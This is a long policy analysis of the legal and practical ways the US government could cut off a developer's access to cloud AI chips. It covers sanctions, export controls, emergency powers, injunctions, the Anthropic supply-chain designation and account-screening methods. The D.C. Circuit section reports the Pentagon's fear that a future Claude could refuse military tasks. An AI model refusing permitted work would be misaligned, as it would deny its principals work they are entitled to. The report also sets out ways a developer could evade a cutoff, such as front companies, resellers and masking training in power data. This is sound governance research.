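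Neither the sanctions regulations nor the proposed rule directly binds a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company. But the sanctions regulations forbid the American parent and its staff from helping the subsidiary serve a listed customer, and the proposed rule has no such general ban. *Executive Order 13984* also limits measures against a particular person to accounts opened or maintained "in the United States". Commerce included these words in the introduction to its proposed rule but not in the rule's text. A court could well apply the limit anyway, in which case a customer banned by name might be able to rent the same company's machines in Dublin or Johor.

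A developer under a special measure would therefore keep much more than one on the sanctions list. It could keep its savings, its half-trained model and any chips it owned, and use them to continue the run abroad. A determined developer might lose some weeks of work and have to go through the trouble of moving. But the government could use a special measure more readily than sanctions, because it would do less damage to the customer's other business and its suppliers.

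### The proposal's status

The proposal appears to be dormant. In February 2026 FR Tracker, a site that matches proposed rules with final ones, showed no final rule for it on the page *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In May 2026 a database of AI laws still listed it as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. There is no known notice of withdrawal, so Commerce could in principle resume work on it.

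On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the only source of the presidential instruction to collect reports on AI training. Executive Order 13984 does not mention AI, so it would be a strained basis for collecting the reports, though Commerce might argue that they help to find hackers and so serve that order's purposes.

The revocation did not affect the customer identification programmes or the special measures, because both come from Trump's 2021 order, which is still in force. It is less clear whether it affected the duties concerning foreign resellers. Biden's order required them explicitly, but Trump's order covers a foreign person who is a "sub-lessee" of cloud services, a term that describes a reseller's customer fairly well.

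If Commerce issued a final rule on 4 January 2027, the 180-day delay in Trump's order would prevent any special measure from binding providers before 3 July. A government worried about a training run already under way would have to use another method.

### Objections to the proposal

Commerce asked for comments twice. It received 21 after an early notice in September 2021 and replied to them when it published the proposal. The second round closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). An agency normally answers such comments when it issues the final rule, so Commerce has not yet replied to the second group of critics.

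Most commenters in 2021 expected the identity checks to be expensive. Providers had no common practice for identifying customers, and usually asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Commerce accepted that some providers would face new costs, and responded by letting each design its own programme around its size and risks. It also offered the exemption for providers with good abuse prevention, which some commenters opposed because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

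Some commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law, and Commerce answered that it had tried to ensure this. Commerce also dropped national identification numbers from the information that providers must collect, although Trump's order had listed them, because it judged that verifying them would be unnecessary and very burdensome. But many of the commenters who raised data protection wanted more disclosure. They complained that European privacy law had made it harder for American investigators to find out who had registered an internet domain.

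Others warned that special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Commerce replied that it had drawn on OFAC's sanctions procedures, among other sources, and had tried to limit costs to American businesses. It also kept a requirement from Trump's order that the Secretary consider, before each measure, whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Neither step answers the objection, because customers may leave over the mere possibility of a measure, before the Secretary considers one. A foreign company choosing where to keep its data for ten years might reasonably prefer a provider that the US government can't order to close its account.

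Commenters also argued that the rule should exclude foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because Trump's order was about American cloud services. Commerce agreed. That was probably the right reading of the order, but of all the changes Commerce made, this one would most help a customer escape a cutoff.

The 2024 comments focused more on whether the rule would work. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, pointed out that only foreign customers would face verification, so an attacker could recruit an American to open the account, or invent an American identity and sign up through an American internet address. IST thought the checks would be little more than an inconvenience to skilled state hackers. It preferred the abuse-prevention alternative, especially if providers shared what they learned.

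In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon. This Chinese state hacking group used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time while preparing attacks on American infrastructure. ITIF also feared that providers would move security staff from hunting attackers to checking paperwork.

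These objections are strong for hackers, who need only a few cheap servers for a short time, but weaker for a large AI developer. Renting 20,000 chips for a month requires negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and a false name and a borrowed credit card won't be enough. The developer would need a real American company to act as a front.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported identifying customers as an important step despite its limits. But they asked BIS to hold off on requiring reports on AI training until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules. The lack of matching rules abroad is an even more serious problem for a cutoff than for reporting, because a developer that is reported may stay with its provider, while one that is cut off has to leave.

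### Why export controls did not already cover renting

BIS has long required licences to send advanced chips to China, but Commerce needed a separate rule for renting them because BIS had decided years earlier that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export regulations do not apply to providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

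The regulations control goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach a foreign person. A processor in Virginia doesn't leave the country when a customer in Shanghai rents it. BIS also held that a foreign user could run software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the user couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. That position made sense in 2009, when the main worry was that requiring a licence for every foreign login would make ordinary cloud services unworkable. It left a serious gap once the United States began restricting chips for their computing power.

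Executive Order 13984 avoided the problem by using IEEPA, which covers services as well as goods. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a commentary in the National Law Review, concluded that no export control would then restrict providing cloud computing. In November 2026 BIS narrowed this gap for data centres abroad, but a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States still generally doesn't need a licence.

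### What BIS can already forbid at home

The National Law Review's conclusion was slightly too broad. Section 744.6 of the export regulations restricts what US persons do, even when they export nothing. Without a licence, they may not provide "support" for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes services they know may assist one of these uses, so renting out processors can qualify.

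In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that applied this to AI. An American provider may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, if the provider knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts.

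Even so, a provider will rarely have this knowledge, because it can see that a customer is running a large job but not what the finished model is for. Under section 744.6, BIS may therefore send the provider an "is informed" letter, saying that a particular activity needs a licence because it could involve one of the forbidden kinds of support. The provider must then stop or apply for a licence, whatever it knew before. BIS used such letters under other parts of the regulations in August 2022, when it told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence.

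BIS could turn these letters into a cutoff by sending one to every American cloud provider and naming the same customer in each. It could do this in days, without a new rule or waiting period. But the letters bind only the firms that receive them. A developer could move to a small provider that BIS had overlooked, and if BIS kept the letters private, that provider would have no reason to refuse. BIS can close this gap by publishing the requirement in the Federal Register, where it applies to every US person. It has restricted Americans' activities this way before. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes how the chip rules of October 2022 included controls on certain activities of US persons, aimed at advanced chip production in China.

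The government can therefore already use a power very similar to a special measure, but much faster, against a foreign developer that works with Chinese military intelligence. The power also applies to Americans abroad, so a US citizen working for a cloud company in Singapore has to comply.

The power is much less certain against a developer whose model is dangerous but has no military customer. BIS could argue that a model able to guide amateurs through making a pathogen "could involve" support for biological weapons. The developer would answer that it is not making a weapon and does not plan to help anyone who is. The developer seems to have the better argument on a natural reading of section 744.6, because the section is about assistance to weapons work and a general-purpose model assists many kinds of work. BIS would have a far stronger case if it had evidence that a particular weapons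 programme intended to use the model.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would remove the obstacle that BIS created in 2009. It would amend the main export control statute to let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote access to controlled items, including through a cloud service. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not yet law.

The bill would let BIS apply its existing tools to cloud computing, but would not itself cut anyone off. The most important tool for a cutoff is the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send certain goods, software or technology without a licence. BIS could then write a rule requiring listed developers to also get a licence to rent advanced chips. The rule would bind every provider without the need for letters. It wouldn't freeze a developer's money, and BIS could act on general grounds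 of national security or foreign policy without first finding a record of hacking. If the bill passes, Commerce will have little reason to revive special measures, except perhaps to deal with hackers who rent ordinary servers.

The Cloud Security Act is more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced it on 26 June 2026. Gottheimer said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to make such reports.

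A provider that reports a suspicious customer could give BIS the evidence it needs to send an "is informed" letter to the rest of the industry. But the provider could lose a paying customer, perhaps a very large one, and the Cloud Security Act's voluntary scheme would give it no legal reason to look closely. Commerce would learn only about customers that providers had noticed and were willing to report. The 2024 proposal would have required reports on every large training run by a foreign customer, whether or not the provider suspected anything.

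## Emergency powers against a customer at home

An American company with American owners is the hardest customer for the government to cut off, because sanctions and the Commerce Department's proposal both apply only when there is a foreign connection. Export controls reach such a company mainly through the foreigners it employs or deals with. If an order like the June 2026 one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were applied to an unfinished model, the foreign engineers would have to leave the project, but their American colleagues could continue the training run.

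The President can't fill this gap by decree. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government therefore needs an existing law that authorizes it to cut off a domestic developer.

Suppose a Texas company with only American owners is training a model on 20,000 H100s at one American cloud provider. It runs smaller experiments at a second provider and keeps copies of its files at a third. Officials believe the finished model could help amateurs make biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, the company has broken no law, and the training run will finish in a month. The government needs an order that binds all three providers and any others the company might try.

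### Wartime control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over communications facilities without first asking Congress or a court. Customers reach data centres mostly by cable, so the government would need the section's power over "wire communication" to act against one. The President can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and the power lapses at most six months after the war or threat ends, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the section. A national emergency is enough to close radio stations, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's document archive. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on the section, is therefore too broad for data centres when it describes the powers as available in wartime or a national emergency.

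The proclamation might not be hard to justify, because in April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington described the country as being in "an active military conflict". The President must also judge the closure necessary for national security and defence, but the facility need not be connected to the war. The order needs only the President's signature and could take effect the same day.

A data centre is much less certain to count as a facility for wire communication. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable, and includes facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The equipment that links a data centre to the internet easily fits this definition. The processors seem not to, because they calculate rather than carry messages. The government could reply that the thousands of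 chips in a training cluster send each other signals by cable. But on that reading almost any office with networked computers is a communications facility, and after the 2026 tariff ruling a court would probably hesitate to find so large a power in a law from the 1940s.

The government could avoid this argument by closing only the data centre's outside connections. The cluster could still finish a job in progress, but the Texas company could not supervise it or download the model.

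Section 706 is also a clumsy way to stop one customer, because it lets the President close facilities but not ban customers. Closing a cloud data centre would cut off every hospital and bank that used it. The President could instead put the data centre under the control of a government department, which could keep serving the other customers and drop the Texas company. The government would then owe the owner compensation. An owner who rejected the government's figure would receive 75% of it and could sue for more. The government would also have to take control of every data centre the company might move to.

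Past uses offer little guidance, because no President is known to have used section 706 against a data centre. Congress gave the President control of telephone and telegraph systems in the First World War, but that authority had lapsed by the Second, according to a congressional report on the bill that created the present wire power. On 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order on the use of radio stations and the priority of urgent messages. President Truman revoked it in 1947, according to the legal notes on GovInfo.

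### Allocating the chips to someone else

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, the government can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President considers necessary.

A priority order would free up chips, but not necessarily by taking them from the customer the government wants to cut off. If the Pentagon placed one for 20,000 chips with the first cloud, the cloud would choose which customers to displace, and it might keep the Texas company.

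An allocation order could be more precise. Commerce's regulations allow it to be a "directive", which can require a firm to stop an activity or forbid it to use its facilities for a particular purpose. Commerce could send every cloud provider a directive not to use AI chips for the Texas company's training. The Act protects firms from liability if they break a contract in order to comply, so providers would have little reason to resist. The Commerce Secretary would probably sign the order, after Defense, Energy or Homeland Security had determined in writing that it served a national defence programme.

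The government has used allocation to keep goods from a class of customers. During a shortage of protective equipment in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval, within about a week of President Trump's instruction to keep such supplies in the country. Foreign buyers lost access because American hospitals needed the masks.

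In the Texas case, there may be no one else who needs the chips. The company could argue that Title I exists to supply the national defence, and that leaving chips idle doesn't do that. Commerce's own regulations support this argument. They allow allocation only when priority orders can't meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and they require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The government would answer that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that preventing a dangerous model from being built serves both.

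The Texas company has the better argument if the chips would sit idle. The government would have a much stronger case if a defence agency needed them, for example to search military software for flaws before an enemy found them. Such a need is believable because AI chips are scarce. But once the agency had its chips, that need would not justify orders to other providers with spare capacity, and the company could rent from them.

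Title I also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal lasted until 30 September 2025, so an order after that date depends on a further extension.

### Injunctions and seizure warrants

A federal court could stop the training run even if there were no war or shortage. The Justice Department would sue the Texas company and ask for an injunction. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing from the company. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

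An injunction is well suited to a cutoff because it can bind firms that are not parties to the lawsuit. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, it covers anyone who receives notice and acts "in active concert or participation" with the defendant. The Justice Department could send copies to the three clouds and every other provider it could identify. A provider that then rented the company chips for the forbidden run would risk punishment for contempt of court.

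However, the government has to show a legal wrong before a judge can ban a training run, not just that officials find it alarming. Federal law authorises injunctions against developing a biological agent, a toxin or a means of delivering one for use as a weapon, but the Texas company isn't doing any of these things.

In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts such information and expressly allows injunctions. AI training has no equivalent law. The government dropped the case months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere.

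The government's best reply is *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against leaders of a railway strike because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. No statute expressly authorised the injunction. The Justice Department could argue that a model likely to cause mass deaths is a similar public danger. But the strike was already stopping trains, while the harm from an unfinished model is a prediction. A judge would want strong evidence, perhaps test results from an earlier version, and might still prefer to leave the matter to Congress.

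Seizure under criminal law is also fast. A magistrate judge can issue a warrant within hours if investigators show probable cause that the property is evidence of a crime or a tool for committing one. In January 2012 federal prosecutors charged the file-sharing company Megaupload with criminal copyright infringement and shut it down. Megaupload was based in Hong Kong but rented more than 1,000 servers from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. The government copied data from some of these servers and left Carpathia storing the rest for a customer that could no longer pay.

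Prosecutors could do the same to an American developer that had, for example, trained its model on stolen weights. They could take its files from all three clouds at once, which would do more lasting damage than closing its accounts. The providers own the chips and could object to losing them, but investigators can seize or copy the data and leave the hardware. But prosecutors can't get a warrant against the Texas company without evidence of a crime. A warrant also applies only to particular property, so a developer with another copy of its files could open an account with a fourth provider.

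### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also pressure cloud companies through their own government contracts, as Hegseth threatened to do in a February 2026 post about Anthropic.

Most of the details here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

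On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The company refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth published his post, which also announced the designation. Neither man cited a legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), a client alert from their law firm.

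The Pentagon gave its legal basis the following week. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different statute, according to Wiley Connect. One statute was section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law. No company had been publicly designated under it before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The other was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which can apply to contracts across the government.

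### What cloud companies had to do

The court papers don't describe any instructions specific to contractors that sell cloud services. Amazon and Google had to work out their duties from orders written for all contractors, and those orders differed greatly in scope.

Hegseth's post banned all business between military contractors and Anthropic, including chip rental. The formal section 3252 designation was much narrower. The government told Judge Lin that its legal effect was to exclude Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems. An early March memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks, and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence companies.

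The designation and the memorandum restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy from Anthropic or use in military work, but not what contractors could sell to Anthropic. A cloud company that kept Claude out of its Pentagon work could apparently continue renting chips to Anthropic for training, and only Hegseth's post said otherwise.

The government conceded that the post had no legal basis but never withdrew it, and its lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. Judge Lin therefore treated the ban as a real order and ruled it unlawful. She also noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

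The post and the designation hurt Anthropic before any court ruled on them. Law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with the company, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts and fears. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in place. Judge Lin's opinion does not mention any cloud provider that stopped serving Anthropic.

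### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to hear challenges under the 2018 law. It won in one court and lost in the other.

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not cover the company. The section concerns an "adversary" that may "sabotage" or otherwise "subvert" a system, which she read as referring to secret attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The government remained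 free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

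Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary that quotes the opinion, explains how the result could differ. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse military tasks. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

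Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects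 the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, although that is a small sample on which to base a prediction.

### Procurement as an indirect cutoff

Even the designation that survived would not stop the Texas company's training run. The 2018 law protects the government's own systems from risky suppliers, and a developer that sells nothing to the government poses no such risk, however dangerous its model may be to the public. If the government designated the company anyway, the three clouds could still rent it chips.

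Informal pressure might achieve more, but mainly against small customers. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, is capped at $9 billion across all four. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to use up to a million of Google's chips was worth tens of billions. A cloud company would not readily give up a customer that large to please the Pentagon, though it might well drop one that rented 20,000 chips. Neoclouds without Pentagon contracts would risk little by taking on the smaller customer.

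The Anthropic case also makes such pressure legally riskier. Judge Lin relied heavily on officials' own statements, including posts that called the company arrogant and woke, though not always in those exact words. She also counted Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against him, because using that law would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need to show that it acted because of the run, not because of what the developer had said about the government.

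### Laws written for AI training

A statute written for the purpose would avoid most of these difficulties. California's legislature came closer than any other in the United States to enacting one when it passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed to be able to shut such a model down completely. The bill would also have regulated operators of large computing clusters, meaning those with fast internal networks and at least the minimum speed set in Executive Order 14110. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed at their rated 8-bit performance. If a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and purpose, and be able to promptly shut down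 the resources the customer was using.

The shutdown duty would have prepared providers for a cutoff without giving any official the power to order one. California's attorney general would still have had to seek a court injunction. The Texas company's 20,000 chips would not have counted as a large cluster unless the cloud had linked them to many more. Newsom objected to this reliance on size, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

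Later laws dropped the idea of a shutdown duty for cloud providers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports. States that want to go further risk a dispute with the federal government, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department the same month to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

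Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report large training runs and safety test results, but it gave officials no power to stop a run. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would forbid developers to release advanced models without taking part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban would cover only release, so the Texas company could finish its model and keep using it internally.

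### Which powers reach which customers

| Power | Who decides | Foreign company | American company with a foreign owner | American company with American owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions listing | Treasury Secretary | Yes, if it meets the criteria | Yes, if listed owners hold at least 50% | Generally no |
| Special measure (proposed) | Commerce Secretary | Yes, with a record of hacking or under a country-wide measure | Only if the account is for or on behalf of a foreign person | No |
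| Export-control letter to providers | BIS | Yes, with a link to weapons or military intelligence | Only with such a link | Only with such a link |
| Section 706 | President | Doubtful, and closes facilities rather than accounts | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Defense Production Act allocation | Commerce Secretary, probably | Possible if national defence needs the chips | Same | Same |
| Injunction | Federal judge | Yes, if the court has jurisdiction and finds a legal wrong | Yes, with a legal wrong | Yes, with a legal wrong |
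| Seizure warrant | Magistrate judge | Yes, for property in the United States linked to a crime | Yes, with a link to a crime | Yes, with a link to a crime |
| Supply-chain designation | Defense Secretary, in the Anthropic case | Limits government purchases, not cloud service | Same | Same |

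## Carrying out the order at every provider at once

A government has to get many companies to act at nearly the same time, whatever legal power it uses. Officials must define the target, notify providers and set an effective time. The providers must then find the customer's accounts, suspend them, preserve the data and report back. No government is known to have done this to an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from ordinary sanctions cases, most of which involved much smaller customers.

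In the earlier example, OFAC adds a foreign developer to its SDN List on Monday 1 March 2027. Suppose the developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s at one American cloud, runs a public chatbot on 3,000 at a second, and gets another 5,000 through a reseller that officials don't know about.

### Defining the target

The simplest order would give only the developer's legal name. Sanctions would still cover every company at least half owned by the developer, but each provider would have to identify those companies itself. Microsoft's screening missed such companies in the years before its settlement with OFAC (2023).

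A longer order would also list known subsidiaries, owners, former names, addresses and tax numbers, and give names in their original script. This would save time and make providers' searches more consistent. But a mistake in the list would cut off an innocent company from every provider at once, and a published list would show the developer which of its affiliates officials had missed. Officials could publish the company names and send more sensitive details, such as internet addresses, only to providers.

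### Whom to notify, and whether to do it publicly

The largest clouds are the obvious place to start, because few other companies can offer 20,000 linked chips. The smaller providers also need to know quickly, since the developer will probably try them next. The United States has no general register of cloud providers, so officials would have to compile their own list. Nvidia's sales records would help, but any list will have gaps. Some of Nvidia's chips pass through distributors to small resellers scattered around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

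A public notice can bind companies that officials missed, but it will also alert the developer. A confidential notice gives the developer less time to react, though it can leak.

OFAC could combine the two by sending the signed listing to the two known hosts an hour before announcing it. The hosts would have to stop service immediately, because their duty begins when they learn of the listing. But that duty doesn't clearly prevent them from warning the customer, so officials might also need a court order requiring secrecy.

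### Setting one effective time

A short delay is enough for the developer to copy its model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. The developer could send it abroad in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The files needed to resume an unfinished training run also contain the training algorithm's working data, so they might be seven times as large and take about three hours to send.

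With an ordinary listing, one provider might act on Monday and another on Thursday, when the notice appears in the Federal Register. A single deadline, such as 18:00 UTC on 1 March, would avoid this. That is 1 p.m. in New York and 10 a.m. in California, so engineers on both coasts would be at work.

A small provider might not have anyone who could search all its accounts by the deadline. If it feared a penalty, it might suspend every customer it was unsure about. The order could instead ban new business with the developer from 18:00 and give providers that know of no dealings with the developer another day to search their existing accounts.

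### Matching the order to accounts

Providers can find the developer's accounts through names, ownership, payment records and computing use. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and who owns it.

Name screening is the cheapest method. Software compares each account name with the names in the order and gives each pair a similarity score. One common measure, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. It works well for typing errors but poorly for abbreviations. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, gives some examples. One change turns "NPC International" into "NVC International", a different company, but it takes twelve to produce "N.P.C. Int'l", which is the same company. A provider that accepts scores low enough to catch the abbreviation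 will also flag many unrelated customers.

To find an owner, the provider has to ask the customer and check the answer against company filings. Avellar and Grunewald think that specialised search platforms can uncover hidden ownership before a sale, but they rate enhanced KYC checks as only moderately effective overall and unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A provider can respond to an order quickly if it checked ownership when it signed the contract, but not if it collected only an email address and a card number. The Commerce Department has proposed requiring providers to collect more, but that requirement is not in force.

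Payment records can connect accounts under different names, for example when one parent company pays for all of them. The provider first has to combine its records. OFAC found that Microsoft's screening didn't combine the names, addresses and tax numbers in its various databases.

A provider can find customers of the right size from its usage records. Egan and Heim pointed out that providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. Very few customers use close to the 14.4 million chip-hours that 20,000 H100s provide in 30 days, which is enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

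*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, says that usage patterns become harder to recognise when a developer spreads training across several providers. The providers would need to compare records to see the whole run. Egan and Heim wanted the government to explain how providers could share such information without breaking antitrust law.

A company that only houses a customer's own chips may not see what the chips are doing, but it can measure their electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm in power use that a training run produces as the chips repeat the same cycle of work. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

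They also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. The most effective method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, this method required about two to four times as much compute for the same result. Training may be harder to detect in real data centres than in simulated ones, especially when many customers share a building.

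### Screening a million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, five of which belong to the developer or its subsidiaries. At a loose setting, its name-screening software finds 80% of the true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It will find four of the five and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 2,500 is correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 50 reviewers will need a little over four working days.

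Language models could reduce the work. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, they cut false alarms by 92% and raised the detection rate by 11%, on average, compared with the best older method. The table shows the loose setting with those gains applied and a stricter setting with assumed error rates.

| Screening method | False alarms | True matches found, out of 5 | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting: finds 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 4 | 1,667 hours |
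| Strict setting: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 167 hours |
| Loose setting with a language model's gains | 800 | 4.4 on average | 134 hours |

The gains might be smaller in a real search. Allen and Hatfield tested only names and addresses from ten Western countries, with none from China or Russia. Half of their test pairs were true matches, compared with five in a million here. The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the older software, and the paper recommends using them only for uncertain cases.

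At the loose setting, a provider that immediately suspended all the accounts it flagged would cut off about 10,000 innocent customers. If it checked every flagged account first, the developer might keep its accounts for four days.

### Why a large customer is easier to find

A provider looking for a large AI developer can check only the accounts that rent the most AI chips. Suppose 200 of its million accounts rent more than 1,000 chips each. If checking who owns an account takes four hours, 50 reviewers could check all 200 in two days, starting with the largest.

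The provider's staff would probably recognise a customer with 20,000 H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that customer pays about $29 million a month, and it will have worked with the engineers who set aside and connected its machines. A customer with eight chips pays about $11,500 a month and may have signed up online without speaking to anyone.

Starting with the largest customers works well for finding a training cluster, but it doesn't help find a backup copy of the model, which may be in a small storage account.

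Resellers and front companies are the main gap. In the example, the developer would keep the 5,000 chips it gets through the reseller even if both known hosts obeyed immediately. The order could require resellers to identify their users, but providers would still depend on the resellers to do so honestly.

### Why screening failed at Microsoft, Amazon and SAP

OFAC's settlements with large technology companies show how screening fails in practice. OFAC calls the breaches "apparent violations".

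| Company and year of settlement | Period | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement with OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 2012–2019 | 1,339 | $12.1 million | $2.98 million |
| SAP, 2021 | 2013–2018 | 190 | $3.7 million | $2.13 million |
| Amazon, 2020 | 2011–2018 | No total published | About $269,000 | $134,523 |

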